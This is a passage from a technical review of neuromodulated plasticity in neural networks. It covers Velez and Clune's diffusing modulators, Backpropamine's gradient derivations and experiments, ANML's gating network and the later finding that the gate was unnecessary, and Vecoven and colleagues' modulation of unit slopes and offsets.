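The maximum is 400 because a network normally cannot learn both rules before the end of its second season, which leaves five seasons in each of the 80 environments.

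The wired networks' score of 84 came from environments where the summer and winter rules happened to be identical. Any of the three digits can be the deciding one, and either of its values can be good, so there are six possible rules. The two seasons' rules should therefore match in about one in six environments, or 13 of 80, and they matched in 14. A network that learned the summer rule in those environments also had the right rule for winter, so it could score in all six seasons, for a total of 14 × 6 = 84. The typical wired network apparently never held two different rules at once.

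The retention figure of 29.6 per cent probably has the same origin. If a network kept both rules in the 14 matching environments and forgot the old rule at every change of season in the other 66, then over the five changes in a lifetime it would retain 140 of the 470 associations it had held beforehand, or 29.8 per cent. The test score of 0.75 also fits, because winter was the last season before the test, and a network that had learned only the winter rule would score 1 on winter foods and 0.5 on summer foods.

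The wired networks could learn, but their performance fell sharply at each change of season because they had to learn the rule again. The networks with diffusing sources performed steadily from the third season onwards. They scored even higher with learning switched off, since they no longer had to make the mistakes that learning requires.

### How the modules formed

Velez and Clune worked backwards from each output to find where each rule was stored. At every node, they removed different combinations of incoming connections and kept the smallest set that preserved the node's activity closely enough. This left one group of connections that mattered for summer, another for winter, and sometimes a third for both. They checked these groups by removing single connections. Removing a summer connection lowered only the summer score, while removing a shared one lowered both scores.

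The best networks usually had two separate paths, each running from the digit that mattered in one season to that season's output. When the same digit mattered in both seasons, a shared connection sometimes split into two paths. The worst networks had tangled paths or had lost the link to an important input or output.

Velez and Clune also recorded which of these connections changed during learning. In the networks with diffusing sources, the summer path changed in summer and the winter path in winter. In the wired networks, learning in one season altered connections that the other season needed. A few wired networks developed separate paths, and they also forgot less. Velez and Clune conclude that separate modules prevent forgetting and that diffusion makes them much easier to evolve.

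The layout of the network explains much of this pattern. The two sources are six units apart and each reaches only 1.5 units, so no node can receive both signals. Connections into nodes near the left source can change only in summer, and those into nodes near the right source only in winter. All other connections stay as evolution set them. The layout therefore separated learning by season from the start, but evolution still had to route each output through the region where its rule could be learned.

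### What the experimenters supplied

The network in this experiment did not learn to control its own plasticity. Velez and Clune chose the number of sources, their positions and their reach, and they connected each source directly to one season's feedback. No node in the network computed the signal, and the network could influence it only by eating or not eating, since uneaten food produced no feedback. The signal still differed from an externally scheduled hyperparameter because it depended on the consequences of the network's behaviour, but Velez and Clune wrote the formula that turned those consequences into m.

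The network also never had to infer the season. Each season had its own feedback input and its own source, and the experimenters read the output for the current season. An animal that had to recognise winter from the weather or from a series of unexpected poisonings would face a much harder problem.

Velez and Clune openly say that they built the task to divide neatly into two parts and designed the diffusion to favour the solution they expected, because they wanted to test the idea where it was most likely to work. But the wired networks received the same two feedback inputs. Velez and Clune also gave each season its own output and lowered the learning rate from the earlier study's 0.04 to 0.002 to make it easier for the wired networks to evolve modules.

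The comparison does not isolate the effect of diffusion. In both versions, m is a squashed weighted sum of modulatory activity. The wired networks multiply each modulatory neuron's activity by a connection weight, and the diffusing networks multiply each of the two sources' activities by g(d). Since the chemical does not move over time, g(d) works like a fixed connection weight that depends on distance, so a wired network with the right connections could in principle produce the same signals. The diffusing networks had a suitable set of connections from the first generation, while the wired networks had to evolve theirs through many separate mutations. A further treatment with modulatory neurons hand-wired to the same two regions would have shown whether diffusion added anything beyond good targeting.

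Preliminary experiments suggest that targeting the modulation was the hard part. Velez and Clune tried evolving the positions of the diffusing modulatory nodes and the connections into them. The evolved networks tended to have irrelevant inputs to these nodes, which switched on learning in the wrong season, or to have the nodes so close together that their regions were no longer separate. Husbands and colleagues had successfully evolved the positions of gas-emitting nodes, but their robot had a single task and its gases did not have to protect earlier learning.

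Velez and Clune showed that a small network of 33 nodes can learn a second task without losing the first if learning for each task happens in its own region. They did not show that a network can discover which regions to use, and a third season would have needed a third source and a location for it.

### Later work on diffusion and forgetting

Barretto-Bittar, Levina and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion of Neuromodulators for Temporal Credit Assignment*, simulated a signal that spreads over time. Their units sit on a grid and communicate in brief pulses, as nerve cells do. Only a tenth of the possible feedback connections exist, so most units receive no direct information about the network's errors. The error signal spreads to them from the units that do. In the main experiments, three-quarters of the signal survives each time step and divides equally among the unit's own position and its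 eight neighbours, so a signal of 1 becomes about 0.083 at each of the nine positions. Each connection multiplies the signal that reaches it by an eligibility trace.

Spreading the signal improved learning on all three tasks. Networks with random connections benefited about as much as those in which neighbours were more likely to be connected, so the improvement may come mainly from getting some signal to units that would otherwise receive none. The experimenters again computed the error outside the network and set the rules for spreading it. The tasks did not test forgetting.

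Research on forgetting in evolved networks has also continued without modulatory signals, though *Continual Evolution Strategies in Control Tasks* (2026) describes evolutionary approaches to the problem as rarely explored. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest comparison so far. Its networks have fixed weights, so they adapt only through evolution. The tasks change during evolution, either through a sequence of twenty or by alternating between two, much like the seasons in the foraging task.

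Nisioti and colleagues tested two evolutionary methods. Evolution strategies keep one network, try many slightly altered copies and move its weights towards those of the copies that did well. Genetic algorithms keep a group of the best networks and mutate them. Genetic algorithms learned new tasks best but forgot more. Evolution strategies most often balanced learning and remembering best. They clearly beat every gradient-based reinforcement-learning method in eight of the eighteen settings, and no gradient-based method clearly beat both evolutionary methods in any setting.

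Nisioti and colleagues explain the result by disturbing the networks' weights. Evolution strategies find solutions that still work after sizeable changes to the weights, so the sets of weights that solve the old and new tasks are more likely to overlap, and the search can then settle on weights that solve both. Velez and Clune prevented forgetting by keeping the two tasks' learning apart, whereas here a single set of weights serves both tasks. Sharing weights this way has trouble when the tasks conflict. When the researchers reversed the meaning of the network's actions at each switch in two standard control problems, Acrobot and MountainCar, evolution strategies learned only one of the two versions.

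## Backpropamine: training the modulatory signal by gradient descent

Unlike evolution, gradient descent needs a score that changes smoothly as the network's constants change. A plastic network can meet this requirement, even though its weights at any moment depend on everything that has happened in the episode. The three-factor rule consists of multiplications and additions, which have simple derivatives, so a computer can trace the effect of any constant on the score through every weight change and later response.

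In *Learning to learn with backpropagation of Hebbian plasticity*, Miconi (2016) derived the necessary formulas for small networks without a modulatory signal. Miconi and colleagues added the signal in *Backpropamine*, first presented at a conference in 2019. The name combines dopamine with backpropagation, the usual method of calculating gradients, which works backwards from the error.

### Plastic connections that gradient descent can train

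Miconi, Clune and Stanley (2018), in *Differentiable plasticity*, extended the method to recurrent networks with millions of trainable constants. Each connection has a fixed weight w, a plasticity coefficient α and a plastic weight H, which they call the Hebbian trace. The activity of a receiving unit is:

receiving activity = tanh(sum over its inputs of (w + α × H) × sending activity)

The sending activity comes from the previous time step. After each step, the plastic weight changes:

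new H = (1 − η) × H + η × sending activity × receiving activity

H is a running average of the product of the two activities, and gradient descent trains η as well as w and α. With η at 0.01, one step with activities of 0.8 and 0.5 moves H from 0 to 0.004. At this setting, H loses 1 per cent of its value at every step, which keeps it from growing without limit but makes memories fade when the units are silent. In some experiments, the researchers instead used Oja's rule, which limits growth without that fading.

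Their most striking result came from a memory test. In each episode, a network of 1,001 units saw five new patterns of 1,000 black or white elements. The set appeared three times in random order. The network then received one of the patterns with half its elements blanked out and had to fill them in. After about 200 training episodes, it got fewer than 1 per cent of the elements wrong.

Miconi and colleagues could not train a network without plastic weights to do this. They tried an ordinary recurrent network and a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network with internal gates that control what its units store and release. To get a comparison, they had to shrink the task to two patterns of 50 elements. An LSTM with 2,050 units then learned it imperfectly after about 500,000 episodes, while a plastic network with 51 units brought its error below 0.01 within 2,000. They acknowledge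 that the task suits plastic networks particularly well. Researchers had known since 1982 that hand-designed Hebbian networks could complete patterns, but this work newly showed that gradient descent could find such a network by itself.

Networks also performed better when each connection had its own coefficient α than when all connections shared one. This was true in a version of the memory test with photographs and in a maze task, where networks with a shared coefficient got stuck at a low score. It was therefore useful to have gradient descent set where the network should be plastic.

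It could also have a limited influence on how memories changed over time. In one of the 2016 experiments, a network saw each of two random patterns once with its label, then had to name the patterns whenever they appeared. Halfway through the episode the labels swapped, and the network saw each pattern once with its new label. Every network that learned to cope with the swap had negative coefficients on the connections from the patterns. When Miconi prevented the coefficients from going negative, the networks failed. A negative coefficient reverses the Hebbian feedback loop, so a plastic weight shrinks with use instead of growing. By the time of the swap, the old association was weak enough for a single example to replace it.

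That solution relied on the swap always coming at the same point in the episode. The coefficients and the learning rate were constant, so the network could not keep a memory while it was correct and weaken it when the labels changed. Miconi named modulation of plasticity as the natural extension. Miconi, Stanley and Clune (2018) returned to the idea in *Differentiable Plasticity*, a company article about the later work, where they asked what would happen if a network controlled its own plasticity.

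### Two ways to add the signal

*Backpropamine* has two versions. The simple version replaces the learning rate with the modulatory signal M(t):

new H = clip(H + M(t) × sending activity × receiving activity)

Here "clip" limits each plastic weight to between −1 and 1. The rule no longer has the fading term, so the plastic weights stay the same when M(t) is zero. The unmodulated comparison networks used a constant η in place of M(t).

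The second version, which Miconi and colleagues call retroactive modulation, gives each connection an eligibility trace E:

new H = clip(H + M(t) × E)

new E = (1 − η) × E + η × sending activity × receiving activity

The rate η, which gradient descent also trains, now determines how quickly the eligibility trace builds up and fades. The design is based on the experiments on the timing of dopamine.

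In the tasks with rewards, M(t) is one more output of the network. It is a weighted sum of the recurrent units' activities, passed through the hyperbolic tangent, so it lies between −1 and 1. The units that store information and determine actions therefore also generate the signal. The design links M(t) to reward only by giving the network the latest reward as an input.

A small example shows the difference between the two versions. Suppose the sending unit has an activity of 0.8 and the receiving unit 0.5 at step 1, and both have zero activity afterwards. The rate η is 0.5, the eligibility trace starts at zero, and the modulatory signal is zero until step 3.

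| Step | Product of activities | E at this step | M(t) | Change in H, retroactive | Change in H, simple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, good outcome | 0 | 0.1 | +0.9 | +0.09 | 0 |
| 3, bad outcome | 0 | 0.1 | −0.9 | −0.09 | 0 |

The joint activity puts 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2, into the eligibility trace. The silent step halves it to 0.1, and the signal then turns it into a lasting change of 0.09 in one direction or the other. In the simple version, the signal multiplies a product that has already returned to zero, so the plastic weight stays the same whatever the outcome. (The labels "good" and "bad" are only for illustration, since a trained network may use the opposite signs.)

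A recurrent network can partly get round this limitation if its units keep information about an earlier event in their activity until the delayed reward arrives. The simple rule can then change the connections between the units that are active at that point.

### How the gradient reaches the signal

Gradient descent requires calculating how the loss, the number it is meant to reduce, would have changed if the signal M(t) had been slightly larger at a given step. M(t) affects the loss only by changing plastic weights that the network uses later, so the calculation works backwards from the loss, through those weights, to M(t).

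Take a single connection in the retroactive version. If M(t) rises by a small amount, the plastic weight after the update rises by that amount times E. Let G(t+1) be the change in the total loss for each unit of change in the plastic weight at the next step. The connection then contributes G(t+1) × E(t) to the gradient. The same M(t) acts on every plastic connection in the layer, so the contributions add up:

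gradient for M(t) = sum over connections of G(t+1) × c(t) × E(t)

The clipping factor c(t) is 1 if the update keeps the plastic weight between −1 and 1, and 0 if it would take the weight past either limit. In the simple version, the product of the two activities replaces E(t).

G itself comes from working backwards through the episode. A plastic weight matters in two ways: the network uses it at the current step, and it carries over to the next one. This gives:

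G(t) = δ(t) × α × sending activity + c(t) × G(t+1)

Here δ(t) is the rate at which the loss changes with the receiving unit's total input at step t, including all later effects. The first term covers the connection's current use, and the second covers the later effects of the value it passes to the next step. The calculation starts at the end of the episode, where no later use remains, and runs back to the beginning.

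The example continues with a single later use of the connection, where α is 2, the sending activity is 0.8 and δ is −0.5. The negative δ means that more input to the receiving unit would reduce the loss. G is then −0.5 × 2 × 0.8, or −0.8. The eligibility trace was 0.1 when the signal arrived, so the connection contributes −0.8 × 0.1, or −0.08, to the gradient for M(t). This is negative, so a larger signal at that step would have lowered the loss, and gradient descent will push the signal up.

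To do so, it has to change the weights that produce the signal. If a recurrent unit with activity h feeds the modulatory output, the gradient for its weight is:

gradient for the weight = sum over steps of (gradient for M(t)) × (1 − M(t)²) × h

When M(t) is 0.9, the middle factor is 0.19, so if h is 1, the contribution of −0.08 becomes about −0.015. The next time the network is in a similar state, it will produce a slightly stronger positive signal. A signal close to 1 or −1 is hard to adjust because the middle factor approaches zero.

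Clipping can remove a connection's contribution to the gradient. Suppose the plastic weight had been 0.95 when the signal of 0.9 arrived. The update would have taken it to 1.04, so clipping would have set it to 1. A signal of 0.8 would have taken it to 1.03, and clipping would still have set it to 1. Small changes in M(t) therefore don't change this plastic weight, so its gradient with respect to M(t) is zero.

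Earlier signals that helped build up the weight also receive no gradient from its use after it reaches the limit, because the new value is 1 whether the old one was 0.95 or 0.96. They can still receive gradient from its use before then. Other connections are unaffected, and a signal of the opposite sign restores the gradient at once. For example, a signal of −0.9 takes the weight from 0.95 to 0.86, well inside the limits. A network would have trouble learning to control its signal only if many of its important plastic weights spent most of the episode at a limit.

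While H stays within the limits, clipping passes G from one step to the next at full strength. If H instead decayed by 1 per cent at every step, G would also shrink by 1 per cent per step, and only 13 per cent of it would remain after 200 steps. This may be one reason why clipping performed as well as or better than the earlier methods, although Miconi and colleagues did not test this explanation.

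Standard software carries out these calculations, but they take a lot of memory because the backward pass needs the values that the plastic weights had at every step. A recurrent layer of 200 units has 40,000 connections, so an episode of 200 steps produces 8 million plastic-weight values but only 40,000 unit activities. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Hebbian and Gradient-based Plasticity Enables Robust Memory and Rapid Learning in RNNs*, cite this memory requirement as an obstacle to using plastic networks for large language models.

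Tasks with rewards need another step, because the reward comes from the environment, outside the network, and has no gradient of its own. Miconi and colleagues used advantage actor-critic, a standard reinforcement-learning method. The network produces a probability for each action and a prediction of future reward. If an action leads to more reward than predicted, the method changes the network's constants to make that action more likely. The probabilities depend smoothly on the plastic weights, so the gradient can flow back through them to M(t).

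### Learning which cue matters

The first experiment resembled a laboratory task for animals. At the start of each episode, the computer generated four cues, each a random string of 20 binary digits, and chose one as the target without telling the network which. In each trial the network saw two of the cues in sequence, then a prompt to respond. It had to answer 1 if the target was one of the two and 0 otherwise. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1. An episode lasted 200 time steps, enough for about 15 trials.

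The network cannot identify the target from a single trial. If it answers 1 and receives a reward, the target could be either of the two cues it has just seen, so it has to combine evidence across trials. It also has to remember cues that it has not seen in earlier episodes. A varying number of blank steps separates the events, so the network cannot rely on fixed timing.

Miconi and colleagues trained each type of recurrent network ten times, with 200 units per network. Only the connections within the recurrent layer were plastic. The networks received the current cue, the time since the start of the episode, their last response and the last reward. Both modulated versions learned the task. The networks with unmodulated plasticity failed, and so did the networks without plastic weights, which had to rely on their activity alone.

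This comparison avoids a weakness of the maze experiments with evolved networks, where the unmodulated networks had to leave every connection plastic. Here every network with plasticity had a separate trainable coefficient for each connection, so the unmodulated ones could also keep some connections fixed. Only the modulated networks could change the rate and direction of learning during the episode. The experiment did not measure how much of that ability they needed. Miconi and colleagues did not include networks whose signal followed a preset schedule or just copied the reward.

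A further experiment narrowed down when modulation was necessary. It used the same task, but with the same four cues (1000, 0100, 0010 and 0001) in every episode. Unmodulated plastic networks now learned, though somewhat more slowly than modulated ones. When the cues don't change, gradient descent can build the ability to recognise each one into the fixed weights. The network then only has to learn which of the four is the target in each episode.

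Miconi and colleagues infer that modulation helps most when a network has to memorise complex new cues and their association with reward. The results fit this, but the cues in the control were shorter as well as familiar. Testing random four-digit cues, or 20-digit cues fixed across episodes, would have shown which difference mattered. Either way, the complete failure of the unmodulated networks in the main experiment does not mean that unmodulated plasticity cannot link cues with rewards.

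The difference may arise because an unmodulated network records all activity in its plastic weights at the same rate throughout the episode, including the blank steps, the prompts and its own mistakes. A modulated network can change its weights mainly when there is something to record. In related memory tasks, Duan and colleagues found that the plasticity rate that a network generated for itself was high while the items appeared and near zero during the delay that followed.

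### Finding the reward in a maze

The second experiment reused the maze from the 2018 paper. It has 9 × 9 squares surrounded by a wall, with 16 of the squares blocked in a regular pattern. In each episode of 200 steps, a reward is hidden on a randomly chosen open square and stays there throughout. Whenever the agent reaches that square, it receives the reward and reappears at a random place, so an agent that remembers the location can collect the reward many times.

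The agent sees only the 3 × 3 block of squares around it, and the regular pattern makes many places look alike. It has to find the reward by exploring, remember the reward's location, and work out its position each time it is moved to a random square. The network had 100 recurrent units and received the agent's view of the maze, last action and last reward.

Across nine runs of each type, both kinds of modulated network collected more reward than networks with unmodulated plasticity. The gap was smaller than in the first task, because the unmodulated networks could also learn the maze to some extent. Miconi and colleagues plotted training curves and marked the stages where the difference between the simple version and unmodulated plasticity was statistically significant.

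Another group, Garcia Rodriguez, Guo and Moraitis (2022), later ran a wider comparison in *Short-Term Plasticity Neurons Learning to Learn and Forget*. They trained several networks with about the same number of trainable constants on the same maze. They also tested the networks on associative retrieval, in which a network sees a series of paired items and has to recall the partner of one of them.

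| Network | Maze reward per episode | Associative retrieval, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Plain recurrent network | 97.9 | 46.8 |
| Modulated plasticity | 112.2 | 61.5 |
| LSTM | 119.8 | 47.3 |
| Short-term plasticity network | 132.7 | 98.6 |

In the maze, the modulated network again beat a plain recurrent network of similar size, by about 15 per cent. An LSTM, which has neither plastic weights nor a modulatory signal, did better than both. The modulated network beat the LSTM on associative retrieval, although its results varied widely from run to run.

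Garcia Rodriguez and colleagues' own design performed best in both tasks. It has no modulatory signal either. Each connection has its own trained learning rate and decay rate, and the connections from the inputs are plastic as well as the recurrent ones. The researchers were not neutral, since they were evaluating their own design, and they ran only three training runs per network in the maze. But they kept most of the settings that Miconi and colleagues had chosen for the modulated network, which should have helped the modulated network.

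Garcia Rodriguez and colleagues attribute part of their network's advantage to forgetting. In *Backpropamine*, a plastic weight keeps its value until a new update changes it, so removing an outdated memory requires a signal of the right sign while the right units are active. In their network, each connection can forget at its own pace without any signal. The comparison does not isolate the effect of forgetting, because the two designs also differ in which connections are plastic. It shows that modulation was not necessary for a high score in this maze.

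### Predicting the next word

The third experiment had no rewards. The task was to predict the next word in the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text with about 929,000 words for training and 82,000 for testing. The measure of success was perplexity, for which lower is better. A perplexity of 100 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely words.

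Miconi and colleagues started from LSTMs, which were then a leading type of language model. Each LSTM unit has one recurrent path that carries content and three that control the gates. Miconi's team made only the content path plastic. To keep the comparison fair, they shrank the plastic models slightly so that the extra coefficients did not increase the total number of trainable parameters.

The smaller model had 4.8 million parameters and two LSTM layers of roughly 200 units each. The researchers tuned each of the four versions separately, using the same amount of search for each, then trained each version 16 times.

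| Small model | Mean test perplexity |
|---|---|
| Ordinary LSTM | 104.26 |
| With unmodulated plasticity | 103.80 |
| With simple modulation | 102.65 |
| With retroactive modulation | 102.48 |

The total improvement was 1.78 points, or 1.7 per cent. Plasticity alone accounted for about a quarter of it, and adding the simple signal accounted for most of the rest. These differences are small but larger than chance would readily explain. The eligibility trace added only 0.17 points, just short of statistical significance. That is not surprising, because the task has no delayed reward and each prediction can be checked immediately against the next word.

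The larger model had 24.2 million constants and three LSTM layers. Its median perplexity over five runs fell from 62.48 to 61.44 with simple modulation, again by 1.7 per cent. The worst modulated run, at 61.68, was better than the best ordinary run, at 62.40. Miconi and colleagues took most of the settings from the existing model without tuning them for the plastic version. But they did not train a large model with unmodulated plasticity, so we cannot tell from this result how much of the gain came from the signal.

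The signal was also less uniform than in the first two tasks, because each LSTM layer had its own modulatory neuron, which took its input from that layer's activity. In preliminary tests, a single modulatory neuron for the whole network did worse, and so did a separate one for every unit. Miconi and colleagues dropped both designs early and gave no figures, so this is only weak evidence that an intermediate number of signals works best.

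Even within a layer, the signal's value varied across connections. In the small model, each plastic connection had a trained weight that scaled the signal. In the large model, each unit had one such weight for all its incoming connections. If the signal is 0.5 and two units have weights of 0.2 and −0.1, their learning rates are 0.1 and −0.05. The same rise in the signal therefore speeds up Hebbian learning in the first unit and its reverse in the second. During use, the signal changes the size of the rates but not their proportions.

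These language results are now of historical interest. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, reported a perplexity of 20.50 on the same benchmark. GPT-3 had not trained on the benchmark's training set, but it was thousands of times larger than the bigger LSTM and had learned from far more text. It was also a transformer, the type of network that has since replaced LSTMs in most language models. A gain of 1.7 per cent in an LSTM is weak evidence of whether modulated plasticity would help a modern system.

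Researchers have continued to develop related ideas. *Speed Always Wins* (2025), a survey of efficient language models, describes layers that keep a rapidly changing matrix of associations and correct it as each piece of text arrives, and *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) controls erasing and writing separately in such a layer. But according to *NeuroPlastic* (2026), which proposes a new optimiser, researchers have tested differentiable and modulated plasticity, the approach *Backpropamine* uses, mainly on small recurrent networks.

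### What the signal did

Miconi and colleagues examined the modulatory signal, M(t), only in the first task, the one with the hidden target cue. They plotted it alongside the reward for one episode from each of eight trained networks, four with simple and four with retroactive modulation. All eight networks performed well, so the differences between their signals don't reflect differences in how well they learned.

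The signal clearly responded to reward, but the response varied from step to step and from network to network. One retroactive network tended to produce a negative signal after a positive reward and a positive signal after a negative one, while one simple network tended to do the opposite. Many networks, especially the simple ones, produced a negative signal on the step just after the reward. Two retroactive networks produced a strongly positive signal followed by a strongly negative one.

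None of this straightforwardly matches the standard account of dopamine, in which it signals a reward prediction error. That error is positive when an outcome is better than expected, and it would have the same sign in every network. Miconi and colleagues compared M(t) only with the reward received, so their plots cannot rule out that some of the signals also reflected expectations. The networks also predicted future reward for use by the training method, but the modulatory signal did not have to depend on that prediction.

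Modulatory signals of opposite sign can produce the same behavior. A connection's plastic part is α × H, so the sign of the signal matters only in combination with the sign of the coefficient α. Suppose that, in any trained network of this kind, we reverse the sign of every weight leading into the modulatory output and of every plasticity coefficient. The signal then has the opposite sign at every step. Each plastic weight H starts at zero and receives the opposite changes, so its sign is reversed too. The product α × H is therefore unchanged, and the network gives exactly the same responses as the original on every trial.

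Every trained network therefore has an equivalent that performs equally well with a signal of the opposite sign. Gradient descent favours neither, and the random starting values presumably determine which one it reaches. A positive M(t) does not by itself mean that a behaviour should be strengthened or that it went well. Even within one network, a positive signal increases the influence of a correlation through connections with a positive α and reduces it through those with a negative α. This complicates interpreting the sign of the signal as the valence of an emotion.

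Mirror images cannot account for all the variety, however, because reversing the sign of a signal with one peak does not produce a peak followed by a trough. The networks that responded differently must have differed in more than the signs of their weights, and they may have used different methods to find the target. Miconi and colleagues left open how the signals made the networks learn so well. The plastic weights, the recurrent activity and the signal all influence one another at every step, which makes them hard to study separately. Levine and colleagues later removed the recurrent connections and moved the signal into a separate control network, partly to make such an analysis easier.

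## Networks that modulate activity as well as learning

In *Backpropamine*, the modulatory signal affects behaviour only by changing plastic weights, so its influence starts at the next time step. Biological neuromodulators also change how strongly a neuron responds to its input. Two designs published in early 2020 imitated this effect in networks trained by gradient descent. In one, ANML, a second network scales the activity of an image classifier while the classifier learns. In the other, from the University of Liège, a modulatory signal sets the slope and offset of each unit's response, and no weights change during an episode.

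### ANML's gate

Beaulieu, Frati and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Continually Learn*, wanted a network that could learn hundreds of new characters one after another without catastrophic forgetting. Three members of the *Backpropamine* team were among the researchers. ANML, short for A Neuromodulated Meta-Learning Algorithm, has two networks that see the same image. The prediction network extracts features in three layers and passes them to a final layer, which names the character. The gating network produces a number between 0 and 1 for each feature, and the prediction network multiplies the feature by that number before the final layer receives it. *Meta-Learning with Sparse Experience Replay for Lifelong Language Learning* (2020), which adapted ANML to text, writes the design as one formula:

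output = g(e(x) · h(x))

Here x is the input, e extracts the features, h computes the gates and g is the final layer.

The gating network stays constant during an episode, while the prediction network learns by gradient descent from the correct label for each image. ANML therefore has no plastic weights in the sense used so far. Its gate controls learning indirectly, rather than by multiplying weight changes, because the size of a connection's gradient depends on the activity that passed through it.

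Suppose a feature has activity a, its gate is m, and a weight w connects it to an output unit. The feature contributes w × m × a to that unit's total input. Let δ be the rate at which the loss changes with the total input. The gradient for the weight is then δ × m × a, and a learning step with learning rate β gives:

change in w = −β × δ × m × a

If β is 0.1, δ is −0.5 and a is 0.8, the weight rises by 0.04 when the gate is open (m = 1), by 0.004 when m is 0.1, and not at all when the gate is closed (m = 0). The change is exactly proportional to m only for a given δ, because the gate also affects the prediction and therefore the error, which changes δ.

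The gate also scales learning in the earlier layers. If a weight v carries activity x into the feature unit, and that unit is active, the gradient for v through this output is δ × w × m × x. A closed gate therefore prevents this output's error from changing the weights on either side of the gate.

### Why gating learning may not be enough

Beaulieu and colleagues argue that controlling plasticity alone does not stop skills from interfering with each other when they are used. A network might store chess and cycling in separate sets of connections, so that learning one never alters the other, and still do badly at both if the two sets drive the muscles at once.

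A network with two features and one output shows the difference between gating activity as well as plasticity and gating plasticity alone. Both features have an activity of 1 for images A and B. The gates are 1 and 0 for A, and 0 and 1 for B. Learning A raises the first weight by 0.1 and doesn't change the second. If the gates also control activity, B's output doesn't change, because B's gate blocks the first feature. If the gates control only plasticity, the first feature is still active when B appears, and B's output rises by 0.1.

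In general, with activity gating, learning A changes the output for B by:

−β × δ for A × sum over features of (gated activity for A × gated activity for B)

Interference is small when two images leave different features active. Velez and Clune's foraging network avoided interference by having a separate output for each season, an advantage ANML did not have.

### Six hundred characters in a row

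The experiment used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 images of each. Beaulieu and colleagues used 963 characters for meta-training. In each round, the prediction network took 20 learning steps on one character. The researchers then tested the network on those 20 images and 64 others drawn from all the meta-training characters, and adjusted its starting weights and the gating network to reduce the errors. These adjustments therefore favored learning the new character without losing the old ones.

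For the final test, the network learned 600 new characters in sequence from 15 images each, seeing every image once. Only the last layer could change. By the end, the network had made 8,985 updates since it last saw the first character. The main comparison was with OML, an earlier meta-trained network without a gate, which had set the previous record of 200 characters.

| Method | Accuracy on unseen images | Relative loss compared with learning the images in shuffled order |
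|---|---|---|
| ANML | 63.8% | 10% |
| OML, last layer learning | 44.2% | 27.2% |
| OML, last two layers learning | 18.2% | 70.3% |

Networks without meta-training lost 99 per cent of their accuracy when the characters came in sequence. One of them needed 20 passes through the shuffled images to reach 61.8 per cent accuracy, which was below ANML's accuracy after a single ordered pass.

The gate reduced the share of active features from about 53 per cent to 5.9 per cent, yet every feature was active for at least one character. Beaulieu and colleagues also tried to identify characters by comparing each image with its nearest neighbours among the labelled ones. This worked for 57 per cent of images using the features before gating and 81.1 per cent using those after it. The gate values alone gave 70.9 per cent, against 24.3 per cent for an untrained gating network, so the gating network had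 learned to tell characters apart, including ones it had never seen.

### The gate turned out to be unnecessary

None of the original comparisons removed only the gate. OML also had more layers than ANML, and different parts of it learned during meta-training. In *Reset It and Forget It*, Frati, Traft and colleagues (2023) made the comparison with only the gate removed. Several of them had worked on ANML, and they credit Sara Pelivani with pointing out that the gating network wasn't needed.

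They traced most of the benefit to ANML resetting the last-layer weights for the coming character to random values before each round of meta-training. The network thus practised learning a character from scratch, as it would have to in the final test. The table gives accuracy after 600 characters.

| Training method | With resetting | Without resetting |
|---|---|---|
| ANML | 67.0% | 41.5% |
| ANML's method without the gating network | 67.6% | 42.2% |
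| Alternating sequences and mixed batches, no meta-training | 57.0% | 42.6% |
| Ordinary shuffled training | 56.4% | 42.0% |

Removing the gate made no difference, but removing the resets lowered performance by about 25 points. Ordinary training with resets even beat meta-training without them. The nearest-neighbour results show that the trained ANML network used its gate to separate characters, but a network trained without a gate evidently learns to separate them another way. The experiments with simulated bees had already shown that a network can come to use modulation on a task that doesn't require it.

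ANML's accuracy is therefore weak evidence for activity gating. Researchers still use ANML as a baseline. *Acquiring and Adapting Priors for Novel Tasks via Neural Meta-Architectures* (2025) found that an LSTM-based learner scored slightly higher than ANML on the first 19 tasks of a 20-task Omniglot sequence (93.15 per cent against 91.78). Levine and colleagues measured ANML at 70 per cent on a ranking task and 83 per cent on a grouping task.

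### Changing the slope and offset of every unit

Vecoven, Ernst and colleagues (2020), in *Introducing neuromodulation in deep neural networks to learn adaptive behaviours*, a paper first posted in 2018, also split the system in two. The main network sees only the current situation and chooses an action. The modulatory network is recurrent, and it receives the earlier situations, actions and rewards. It produces a short list of numbers, z, which it sends to every unit in the main network. Each unit responds as follows:

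output = σ(slope × input + offset)

slope = z · w_s, offset = z · w_b

The function σ limits the output to between −1 and 1, except in the last layer. Each unit has its own fixed lists w_s and w_b, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. A single broadcast can therefore affect each unit differently. For example, take a unit with w_s = (1, 2) and w_b = (0, 0.4):

| z | Slope | Offset | Output for an input of 0.4 |
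|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.25) | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| (0.5, −0.25) | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| (0.5, −0.5) | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.4 |

In the second row the unit ignores its input, and in the third it reverses its response. GasNets changed slopes in a similar way, but their gases had preset effects, while here gradient descent adjusts both z and each unit's response to it. The number of extra constants grows with the number of units rather than the number of connections, so the method is easier to scale up than one that controls every weight.

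### Three tasks with something hidden

Vecoven and colleagues tested the design on three tasks, each with a hidden fact that changed from one episode to the next.

In the first, the agent has to name the position of a target on a line, but it sees the position plus a hidden offset between −10 and 10. An answer within 1 of the target earns 10 points, and any other answer loses as many points as its distance from the target. Suppose the offset is 4 and the target is at −1, so the agent sees 3. If it answers 3, it loses 4 points, so the target must be at −1 or 7. A second guess tells the agent which position is right, and from then on it can subtract the offset.

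In the second, the agent moves across a plane towards a target worth 100 points while a wind pushes it. The wind's main direction is hidden, and each gust can deviate from it by up to 45 degrees. Vecoven and colleagues define each gust to move the agent as far as its own step does, so an agent that ignored the wind would do badly.

The third task has two visible targets. The agent gains 100 points for reaching one and loses 50 for reaching the other, and it has to find out which is which. After reaching either target, it reappears at a random place.

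Vecoven and colleagues compared the design with ordinary recurrent networks that had the same number of recurrent units and nearly the same number of constants. Over 15 training runs per task, the modulated networks learned faster on average and finished with higher rewards. On the first task they averaged 4,534 points, 97 per cent of the theoretical best of 4,679. But when the researchers removed the hidden layers after the recurrent part, the ordinary network did equally well on that task.

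### What the signal encoded

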